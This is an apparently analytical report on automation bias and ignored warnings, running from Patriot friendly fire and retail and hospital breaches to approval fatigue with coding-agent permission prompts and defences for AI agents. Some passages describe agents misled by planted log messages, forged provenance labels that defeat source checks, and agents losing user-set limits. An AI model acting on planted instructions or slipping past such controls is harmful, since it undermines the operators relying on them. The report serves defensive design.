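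Analysts increasingly get advice from language models, which present their conclusions in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can shoot them down. Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

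The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight towards the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

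It would be easy to blame the crew for trusting the computer, but the inquiry found several separate faults.

| Fault | What the inquiry found |
| --- | --- |
| Classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land |
| Identification | The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for another way of identifying friendly aircraft |
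| Information | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could not see the wider picture |
| Training | Crews had practised against generic threats, and had not focused on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms |
| Trust | The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the aircraft had really been a missile, and the one check they made seemed to confirm the computer's classification. US Central Command found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and both countries' investigations found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

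Around this time, a Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had already introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) summarises an Army Research Laboratory study of how the crews came to trust the system so much. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but crew training never covered this. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged confidence in it. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but warns against blaming the operators too much, who had largely done what the Army trained them to do.

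Training had also left some crews less able to notice a mistake. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow what was happening in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights, which made the problem worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. US Patriot units fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. That is roughly one wrong shot for every 20,000 flights, and a crew that trusted the system was right most of the time, but 18% of the engagements were against their own side.

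The Board recommended giving operators more control, which can help but doesn't eliminate mistakes. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, a similar system that the US Navy uses with more emphasis on human judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

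### Approving an AI agent's commands

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate does not show whether people are paying attention, since most requests may deserve approval. If two developers each see 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and reject 70, both have a 93% approval rate, even if one rejects all 10 dangerous requests and the other approves them all.

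| Developer | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads every command | 10 of 10 | 60 of 990 | 93% |
| Rejects commands at random | about 1 of 10 | about 69 of 990 | 93% |

Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these requests, so to find out whether people are checking, researchers need to know how often people approve the dangerous ones.

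Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who were told they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users reject about 3% of all requests, so by that point the testers were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a typical user is to reject any command. This is fairly strong evidence that many had stopped reading the requests. Some of the decline may be habituation, since the requests all look much the same, and some may be trust in an agent that had caused no trouble so far.

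Developers working on their own projects would probably be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automatic classifier the default for most of its paying users. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone.

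But the comparison is with people who mostly weren't paying attention. Anthropic reported in its earlier article that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and called switching to it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Some of those 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused to approve them, so people do catch some.

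Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions in which users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

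Almost half of users had stopped checking some commands by creating a rule that let the agent run them without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Plans are easier to understand than commands and appear less often, which may explain why people read them. However, users may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they had spotted a danger.

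In the Friendly Fire attack, a classifier let the attacker's program run without the developer being asked. These results suggest that many developers would have approved it if asked.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations may not help people tell a tool's good verdicts from its bad ones, although they are often proposed for that purpose. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested them on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

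An explanation can sound persuasive even when its conclusion is false. In the AIOpsDoom experiments, for example, one agent supported the attacker's false diagnosis with a correct version number. An agent misled by an attacker's message is likely to repeat the attacker's argument in its explanation.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make its answers easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people. Most of the studies used mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the way out. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money they could earn. When the task was hard and the explanation made checking easy, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

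A link to the record that would prove a login harmless is therefore probably more useful to a security analyst than a paragraph on why it looks harmless. The university SOC's AI assistant provided this kind of evidence through screenshots, but nobody measured whether they helped analysts catch the assistant's mistakes.

Good evidence doesn't always stop people from trusting software too much. The research on electronic prescribing suggests that people who check more, for example by consulting drug references, are less likely to follow wrong advice. But some participants followed it even after opening information that was enough to show the software was wrong, because they hadn't taken that information in. Researchers have also tried training people about automation bias, letting them experience the software's failures, and prompting them to verify its advice, all with little success.

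A vendor who wants to show that explanations help should therefore include some wrong verdicts in the test and count how often analysts accept them with and without an explanation. If analysts merely agree with the tool more often, the explanations may have made things worse.

### Why the same people ignore and over-trust machines

In 2016 a Tesla driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. During the same drive, he also relied too much on Autopilot to detect obstacles.

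Ignoring the alerts and trusting the steering are more consistent than they sound, because both were easy and had probably worked well many times before. When checking takes effort, people tend to go with whatever answer is usually right.

One habit can produce both problems, as the company in the earlier base-rate example shows. Only 18 of its 1,018 alerts were true. The last row of the table assumes that 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous.

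| What the person sees | Response without checking | How often that response is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An alert | Close it | 98.2% |
| No alert | Do nothing | 99.9998% |
| An agent's request to run a command | Approve it | 99% |

An analyst who behaved like this would be skipping the check each time, but would seem to distrust the detector's alerts while trusting its silence and the agent completely. Precision largely determines whether skipping the check means ignoring an alert or obeying it.

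Workload affects how often people skip the check, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once. Someone with 200 alerts can't investigate each one as thoroughly as they could a single alert, so they need a shortcut.

The shortcut is a mistake only if checking costs less than the damage it prevents. Suppose reading a command carefully costs 50 cents of a developer's time, and a dangerous command does $1,000 of damage on average. If one request in 100 is dangerous, reading each one prevents an average of $10 of damage, so approving without reading is a mistake. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, reading each one prevents an average of only 10 cents of damage, so skipping it is reasonable. Accepting a machine's judgement without checking is therefore not always automation bias, and ignoring an alert is not always disuse.

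This account explains why people skip checks, but it does not fully explain why the radiologists made errors. They were rating every mammogram themselves, with the evidence in front of them, and a wrong suggestion still changed their answers. Easier checks and lighter workloads would probably not have prevented all of those errors.

It also suggests that analysts' habits will change as detectors improve. When 2% of alerts are true, a busy analyst gets used to closing them. If 95% of the alerts passed on by a better triage agent are true, the same analyst will probably get used to acting on them, and will rarely look at the ones the agent has closed. The SOC would lose fewer true alerts in the queue, but it would have more trouble noticing when the agent was wrong.

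## Warnings that reached an organisation and were not acted on

Most experiments on ignored or over-trusted warnings test one person at one screen. In an organisation, an alert may pass through several teams or companies before anyone acts on it, and it can get lost even if each person behaves fairly sensibly.

### Target, 2013

In November 2013, attackers used a refrigeration contractor's stolen password to enter the network of Target, a large US retailer. They put malware on the tills to copy card details as customers paid, then installed more malware on a server to send the data out of the company.

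The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is a staff report based mainly on press coverage and expert analyses. It says that a detector made by the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the second kind of malware on 30 November, and again when they updated it around midnight on 2 December. Target's antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

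Bloomberg Businessweek, the committee's source for the FireEye alerts, reported that monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alerts to Target's security team in Minneapolis, which did not respond. Target later said that its team had evaluated the attackers' activity and decided that it needed no immediate follow-up, so the team seems to have misjudged the warning rather than overlooked it.

The attackers began moving the stolen data out of Target's network on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert, so a quick response could have prevented most of the damage. Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on 12 December, when the attackers had been collecting data for ten days. Target eventually confirmed that they had stolen 40 million card numbers and personal information about up to 70 million customers.

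The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", so the team had little reason to single it out. The committee's staff thought the team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alerts often.

FireEye's product could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned this function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes a Reuters report in which two specialists said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and interrupted email and web traffic. With the function off, the alerts protected Target only if a person acted on them.

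The same article describes a breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where the attackers set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff dismissed as false positives.

### The Irish health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. In March 2021 a staff member opened a malicious Excel file attached to an email. Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack* dates the first breach to 18 March. Eight weeks later, on 14 May, the attackers set off ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. The HSE shut down its computer systems across the country, and a full recovery took four months, according to the US health department.

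The HSE's board commissioned an independent review from the consultancy PwC, published in December 2021. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the first infected computer had not received new antivirus signatures for over a year. The review found that the computer's antivirus software still detected, on 31 March, two tools that ransomware groups often use. The software did not block them because the HSE had set it only to monitor.

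More warnings arrived just before the attack. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a chapter by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, records that Beaumont Hospital in Dublin found malicious activity on 12 May and alerted the HSE. On 13 May, according to PwC, the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about threats, unaddressed since 7 May, on at least 16 systems. The team asked for the servers to be restarted. The attackers started the ransomware that night.

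The review concluded that the detections "did not result in a cybersecurity incident and investigation initiated by the HSE" (quoted in Vumetric, *Irish Health Service ransomware attack happened after one staffer opened malware-ridden email*, 2021). Restarting a server is a sensible response to a technical fault, but it does little against an intruder who already has other ways in.

The HSE's inaction is harder to defend than Target's decision. A single antivirus alert is often false, but by 13 May the HSE had received warnings from its own software, a hospital and a supplier. Ignoring a warning is rational only when it is unlikely to be true or when acting on it would save little, and neither was the case here.

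The health service's structure probably made it harder to respond. Some Irish hospitals are part of the HSE, while others are separate legal entities that share data with it. A hospital could investigate its own computers and warn the HSE, but someone at the HSE still had to take charge of the wider investigation.

### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet. It had more than 600,000 customers when attackers linked to North Korea broke into the systems that built its desktop app and added malicious code. 3CX then sent the altered app to customers as an official update. According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, the break-in began when a 3CX employee installed trading software that the attackers had also tampered with.

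SentinelOne (2023), which sells EDR software, reported that detections of the app rose suddenly from 22 March. Its product detected the app by its behaviour, stopped the malicious installers and quarantined them by default.

Some customers wrote on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne's software had removed their phone app. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company.

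Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that the company did not take the warning very seriously because security products flagged the app "quite frequently". 3CX uploaded the app to VirusTotal, and none of the antivirus engines there flagged it. Galea told The Register that the company checked again a few days later and got the same result, as quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

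Many customers then created exceptions so that their security software would ignore the app. Some companies that manage security for others did the same, according to ReversingLabs, which sells tools for detecting tampered software.

On 29 March CrowdStrike reported the attack and gave 3CX the details. 3CX confirmed the problem the next day and told customers to uninstall the app.

The damage could have been much worse, but the malicious code waited seven days after installation before fetching a program that stole information from the computer. Fortinet, another EDR vendor, reports that a web page the code needed to fetch the program went offline around 29 March, so many computers that installed the update on or after 22 March probably never received it. 3CX said that the vast majority of systems had contained the malicious files but "were in fact never infected", and suggested that the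 attackers had picked their victims. But CrowdStrike saw attackers directly controlling a small number of computers, and MITRE reports that they later concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency companies.

### Was it reasonable to call the 3CX alert a false alarm?

Customers had good reasons to suspect a false alarm. The app came from its real maker with a valid digital signature, and Apple had checked the Mac version for malware and found none. The app also had a history of false alarms. In Fortinet's tests, even the clean version set off one of the company's rules because of how it normally uses the network. With the seven-day delay, a customer who watched the app for a day or two might see nothing worse.

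Blocking the app also angered some customers because their call centres stopped working, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack*. The company's product had blocked the app, but its own researchers needed almost a day to work out what their AI had detected. This is a marketing article, but the delay is not especially flattering to the product, so that detail is probably true. An ordinary IT department would have had little chance of working it out faster.

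The warning arguably deserved more attention, partly because VirusTotal's engines mostly look for signs of known malware in a file, whereas SentinelOne's product had reacted to what the app did when it ran. A clean scan, though good evidence against old malware, is weak evidence against a new attack. As an invented example, suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being true and the engines find nothing in 98% of harmless programs.

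| If the alert is true, the program is | Chance that the engines find nothing in it | Chance that the alert is true after a clean scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known malware | 2% | 0.1% |
| A newly tampered release | 80% | 4% |

The second scan added little because it used the same service on the same app. It still had some value, since antivirus companies might have learned about the attack after the first scan.

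3CX also had more evidence than any single customer. Several people had complained on its forum, and products from ESET and Sophos had flagged the app as well. If 3CX still put the chance of a real attack at 4%, a $20,000 investigation would have been worthwhile to avoid a loss of $500,000, or less than a dollar per customer.

An investigation might well have found the problem. ReversingLabs discovered that two of the app's components differed from the standard versions, and argued that there was "ample evidence of tampering" even without the EDR warnings. But ReversingLabs sells a product that looks for such evidence, and the company already knew which app to examine.

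The customers' exceptions were often too broad. Fortinet considers it safe to make an exception for the one rule that the clean app sets off, but says that a different rule, which detected the final malicious program, is "very rarely a false positive". Customers who exempted the whole app lost the protection of both rules, when they could have kept the second by exempting the app from only the first. Elastic, another vendor, told its customers not to create exceptions for its alerts on the malicious code.

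Many customers could also have used 3CX's web version instead of making an exception for the desktop app. 3CX said the web version did 95% of what the desktop app did. A small office could have switched to it for a week, although switching a whole call centre would have been harder.

On balance, it was reasonable for customers to suspect a false alarm but risky to exempt the whole app. 3CX's decision to drop the matter after a clean scan is harder to defend, because only 3CX could fully check how the app had been built. Galea later said that the company should have acted sooner. 3CX's forum now has a section called *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, which gives customers an obvious place to report future warnings.

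### Tumbler Ridge, 2026

Organisations outside computer security face the same kind of decision when a detector flags a person who might be planning violence. On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

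O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they found no "credible and imminent planning".

Employees seem to have been more divided than that summary suggests. *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, from Particle.news, cites a Wall Street Journal report that, after the user described scenes of gun violence over several days, about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police.

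Lawsuits filed in September by people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that executives responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations had played any part and said that the executive named in the complaints was not involved. Neither side's account of who made the decision has been established. British Columbia has also sued (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

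The suspect got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company discovered the account only after her name became public.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting, because the police would have received it eight months before the attack. But they could have combined it with whatever else they knew about the suspect, which OpenAI's reviewers could not do.

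OpenAI has since changed its threshold and can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

A lower threshold can also lead to referrals of users who aren't dangerous. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. Outsiders can't tell how many of those users were dangerous and how many were, for example, writing a violent story. They also can't tell how many dangerous users the new threshold still misses.

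### Baltimore, 2025

In October 2025, an AI system that watches security cameras for guns raised an alert about a student holding an empty crisp packet outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert, but police still acted on it afterwards.

The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police for help. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student before finding that he was unarmed.

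The security staff checked the alert and got the right answer, so they had not trusted the machine too much, even though the case looks like automation bias. The danger came from sending the alert to several people without making sure that the cancellation reached them all.

### Gaps between people and companies

Someone has to be responsible for deciding whether a warning is true. In the 3CX case, customers asked 3CX, and moderators sent them to SentinelOne. Any of them could reasonably have assumed that somebody else was investigating. The HSE's supplier and Beaumont Hospital had each done their part by passing on what they knew, but the HSE did not open an investigation.

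The person responsible for a warning still needs an agreed threshold for acting on it. Without one, they have to weigh immediate, visible disruption against an uncertain benefit. An administrator who keeps a phone app blocked will hear from angry colleagues within minutes, and may never find out that the block prevented a theft. OpenAI did have a threshold, but its staff apparently disagreed about whether the case met it. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator quoted by Bond, argues that companies should not set such rules alone and should have to report violent threats.

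3CX wrongly treated a second tool's finding no threat as proof of safety. The Patriot crew made the opposite mistake when they took an unanswered electronic query as confirmation of danger. Both needed to compare how likely the second result was if the first tool was right with how likely it was if the first tool was wrong.

Corrections can also fail to reach everyone. The Baltimore principal missed a cancellation, while 3CX's customers needed to learn after 29 March that a supposed false alarm was real. An exception usually stays in force until someone deletes it, so an administrator who exempted the app on 24 March and then went on holiday could have left it exempt for weeks after the news broke.

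### What is missing from the record

These cases became well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often ignoring an alert is a mistake. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive 1,000 generic malware alerts a year, and one alert in 10,000 is true. Every company ignores every alert, and ten of the 100 true ones lead to disasters that make the news.

| What someone counts | Result |
| --- | --- |
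| Disasters that followed an ignored alert | 10 of 10 |
| Ignored alerts that led to a disaster | 10 of 1,000,000 |

Studying only disasters can't show whether checking all million alerts would have been worth the effort. An investigator who does so will find an ignored alert every time and may conclude that the companies were careless.

To judge Target's team fairly, we would need to know how many "malware.binary" alerts it received that autumn and how many were true. To judge OpenAI fairly, we would need to know how many users had similar conversations and never hurt anyone, but none of these figures are public.

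Most doubtful alerts leave little record. In a thread on 3CX's forum titled *False positive EDR System Alert*, someone reports an ESET alert about a customer's copy of the desktop app, and people reply by asking which version is installed. Nobody writes a report about an alert like this if it turns out to be false. Many warnings that people heeded also go unreported. For example, a customer who left SentinelOne's block in place in March 2023 avoided the 3CX attack and so had little to describe to a journalist.

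Case selection can also bias readers against acting on warnings. The Baltimore case is famous because people acted on a warning and frightened an innocent teenager. Someone who knew only about that case would probably want detectors to trigger police action less easily, while someone who knew only about Tumbler Ridge would probably want them to trigger it more easily.

Hindsight also biases reviewers, because they already know which alert mattered. ReversingLabs examined the 3CX app after CrowdStrike had identified it as malicious. Palo Alto Networks' researchers started before any public warning, so the day they spent better shows how hard the alert was to understand at the time.

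The Irish case depends least on hindsight. A hospital and a supplier had each contacted the HSE directly within two days, so nobody had to pick one true alert out of thousands. An organisation receives few enough such messages to investigate every one, even if most turn out to be false alarms.

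## Designs that reduce both problems, and what they cost

Designers know how to prevent or limit most of these failures, but every remedy raises costs or reduces speed or coverage, and some make a different failure more likely. For example, blocking a tool from deleting files prevents it from wiping a customer database, but also stops it from removing ransomware when no staff are on duty.

### Separating reading from acting

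A virus scanner has to read hostile files and delete them, but separate processes can do these two jobs. In a sandboxed scanner, a process with almost no privileges opens the file and reports a verdict. Another process, which has high privileges but never opens the file, acts on the report. Microsoft added an optional sandbox mode to Defender in 2018.

If the file-reading code runs in a separate process with few privileges, an attacker who exploits a bug in it, like those Ormandy found in Symantec's software, controls only that process. The attacker could still make it report that a virus is harmless, or that an important file is a virus, and the privileged process would accept the report. The scanner also runs more slowly because the two processes have to exchange data about every file.

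Designers can limit agents in a similar way. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, review research on agents that help run networks and cloud services, and arrange these agents on a ladder of increasing authority:

- The agent reads records, summarises them and suggests causes.
- It drafts a change but cannot apply it.
- It applies a change after passing checks it can't bypass, starting with a small part of the system and reversing the change if something breaks.
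- It keeps making changes and checking the results by itself.

Researchers have found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that make changes. A SOC that buys an agent able to lock accounts is therefore relying on a less tested kind of product.

Withholding a permission from an AI agent is safer than telling the agent not to use it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the rule files that people write for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model. Agents can also lose instructions during long tasks, when software shortens their history to make room. In one test, the shortened versions kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set. If an agent has no access to the payroll server, it can't touch the server even after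 losing the instruction to stay away.

### Windows security software outside the kernel

Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that the first version of the Windows endpoint security platform, which Microsoft began developing after the CrowdStrike outage, was generally available on Windows 11. The platform lets security products monitor files, programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and other system objects, and block harmful activity, without their own kernel driver. It also gives Windows a way to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, which the computers that received CrowdStrike's faulty Falcon file did not have.

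Most of the products are not yet available. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike and ESET in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's own Defender will be available only as a preview. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to release theirs in the first half of 2027.

The move out of the kernel is also partial. In *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, Cimpanu (2026) reports that the eight products will rely far less on kernel drivers, but does not report that they will stop using them. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Alex Ionescu, described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" already in Falcon, so customers who install the new Falcon may still run CrowdStrike code in the kernel.

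Some kernel code now belongs to Microsoft instead of security vendors. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026) reverse-engineers the platform and describes a Microsoft kernel driver that watches 45 types of event and can block programs, file operations and registry changes. Security products send it rules. This is probably safer than having each vendor write a driver, since Microsoft can test one piece of code more thoroughly than customers can test eight. But a flaw in the shared driver could affect every product that uses it, and anyone who got past its checks on who may send rules could use it to block legitimate programs.

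Microsoft's own drivers can be dangerous too, including the one Defender uses to remove stubborn malware while Windows is starting. According to SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender's own driver* (2026), Check Point Research showed that an attacker could use it to delete files at the kernel level, including parts of Defender itself. The attacker needs administrator rights first, so Microsoft did not consider a fix urgent, and nobody had seen criminals use the method. Still, the driver would give an intruder with those rights a convenient way to disable Defender.

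If a security product running outside the kernel crashes, Windows keeps working, but the computer may have no protection until the product restarts. For most businesses, that is much better than Windows itself crashing, as it did on eight million computers. But a crash that leaves Windows running may also attract less attention, which would help an attacker who caused it.

### Updates that can be stopped

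Microsoft requires security vendors to release updates gradually in "rings", according to the company's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Each ring is a group of computers that gets the update before the next group, and vendors must monitor the results. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of the 8.5 million Cimpanu reports.

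Microsoft releases Defender updates in stages and can withdraw or replace a bad one. Customers can also set their own rings, or groups of machines that update in turn, for monthly updates, starting with less valuable machines. A hospital might start with office laptops and update intensive care computers last.

The computers in the last ring, which the hospital most wants to protect, then wait longest for protection. Waiting is becoming riskier. Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks* reports that Microsoft wants administrators to install Windows updates faster, because AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. Microsoft still recommends phases, so the practical advice is to shorten each one.

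Reversing an update can fix a crash the update caused, but it can't undo a theft. If a company removed the malicious version of Trivy an hour after installing it, attackers already had its keys.

### Labelling what outsiders wrote

An agent could resist planted instructions better if it knew which parts of its input came from strangers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the source of every document an agent retrieves and checking that data from tools has the expected format. If a field should contain only "true" or "false", a sentence in it is suspicious. It is a position paper without experiments, and the format check would not help with usernames or browser names, where almost any text is valid.

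A label is much more useful if software enforces it. When Pandey and Bhujang marked log fields as untrusted, the protection depended on the model following the marks, and it often didn't. In the systems Shah and Kathrotia describe, software outside the model keeps a label with each piece of data and refuses certain actions if untrusted data influenced them. One such system stopped every targeted attack in a standard set of tests while making the agent only slightly less useful.

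Labels can fail in several ways:

- **An attacker forges one.** In one study, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy is for the software to attach the label when a tool returns data, without trusting anything in the data about where it came from.
- **The agent loses one.** When agents condensed their notes for later use, a claim could survive without the limits on how far to trust it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing a label with each note prevented the unauthorised actions that had followed.
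- **One spreads too far.** If an agent summarises forty records and a stranger wrote one of them, a cautious system marks the whole summary as untrusted.

The spreading label is probably the most awkward for a SOC, because almost every real investigation includes something the attacker wrote. A strict rule would stop the agent from acting in the very cases the company bought it to handle. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted records separately, or keeping outsiders' text out of the model's input and giving it only a reference, much as AIOpsShield does. They consider flooding the system with events an unsolved problem.

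Labels also make it possible to demand better evidence before an agent closes an alert. Tsegai and colleagues showed that it helps not to treat an empty search as evidence of safety. A SOC could go further and accept a "harmless" verdict only if it rests on a record that outsiders can't write to, such as the list of approved maintenance work. A reassuring message in a log would then not count as evidence. People would have to review more alerts, since many harmless events leave no such record. An intruder who had taken over an administrator's account might also be able to add an entry to the list.

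### Alerts that state their odds

Most alerts show only a yes or a vague label such as "high severity". An alert could instead show the probability that it is true, which is useful if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 alerts marked 20% are true. The analyst can then weigh that probability against the time an investigation would take and the harm that ignoring a real attack could cause.

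Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use this rule for when to pass an alert on:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth investigating when the chance that it is real is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. An analyst who investigates only alerts that are probably real would close many that deserved a look.

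On a public collection of network records, the rule reduced the total cost of errors by orders of magnitude compared with uncalibrated scores and a 70% threshold. But no analysts took part in the test, and the 70% threshold was an assumption about how people behave. More than half the records in the collection's standard test set are attacks, so passing on nearly everything adds little to that total. An extra safety rule, which passes on any alert with a chance between 45% and 55%, has no effect when the threshold is 9%, because the main rule already passes on those alerts.

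Evidence from people is older and comes from an experiment in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), in which volunteers tracked a moving target while an automated monitor warned them about a second task. Alarms that showed how likely a problem was could help the volunteers divide their attention, without necessarily adding to their mental load. The experiment doesn't show how security analysts would respond to hundreds of alerts marked as 2% likely to be real. Analysts might reasonably close them all, and an attacker who learned what kept an alert at 2% could keep an attack's alerts at that level.

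### Limits on the number of alarms

Chemical plants and refineries had too many alarms long before SOCs did. Their designers use ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. Both reserve alarms for events that require an operator to respond; other events belong in a log.

They also suggest that about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator in normal running, and that more than ten in ten minutes is a flood. The acceptable rate works out to 48 alarms in an eight-hour shift. The average organisation in Crogl's survey received about 620 alerts a day for each analyst, roughly 13 times as many.

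Hospitals have tried something similar. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes changes to the alarm settings of heart monitors on one ward. The researchers silenced warnings that reset themselves and made certain others keep sounding until a nurse dealt with them. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the staff reported no harm to patients from missed events. A study of one ward can't rule out rare harm, and the researchers measured the number of alarms better than how quickly nurses responded to each one.

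Security teams should be careful with numerical limits on alarms, because the easiest way to meet them is to delete detection rules. Removing a pump's alarm doesn't change how the pump fails, but an intruder may well choose a method that no longer raises an alarm. The definition of an alarm is easier to apply to security. At the supercomputing centre, a single task to repair the logging could have replaced most of the alerts about its failure.

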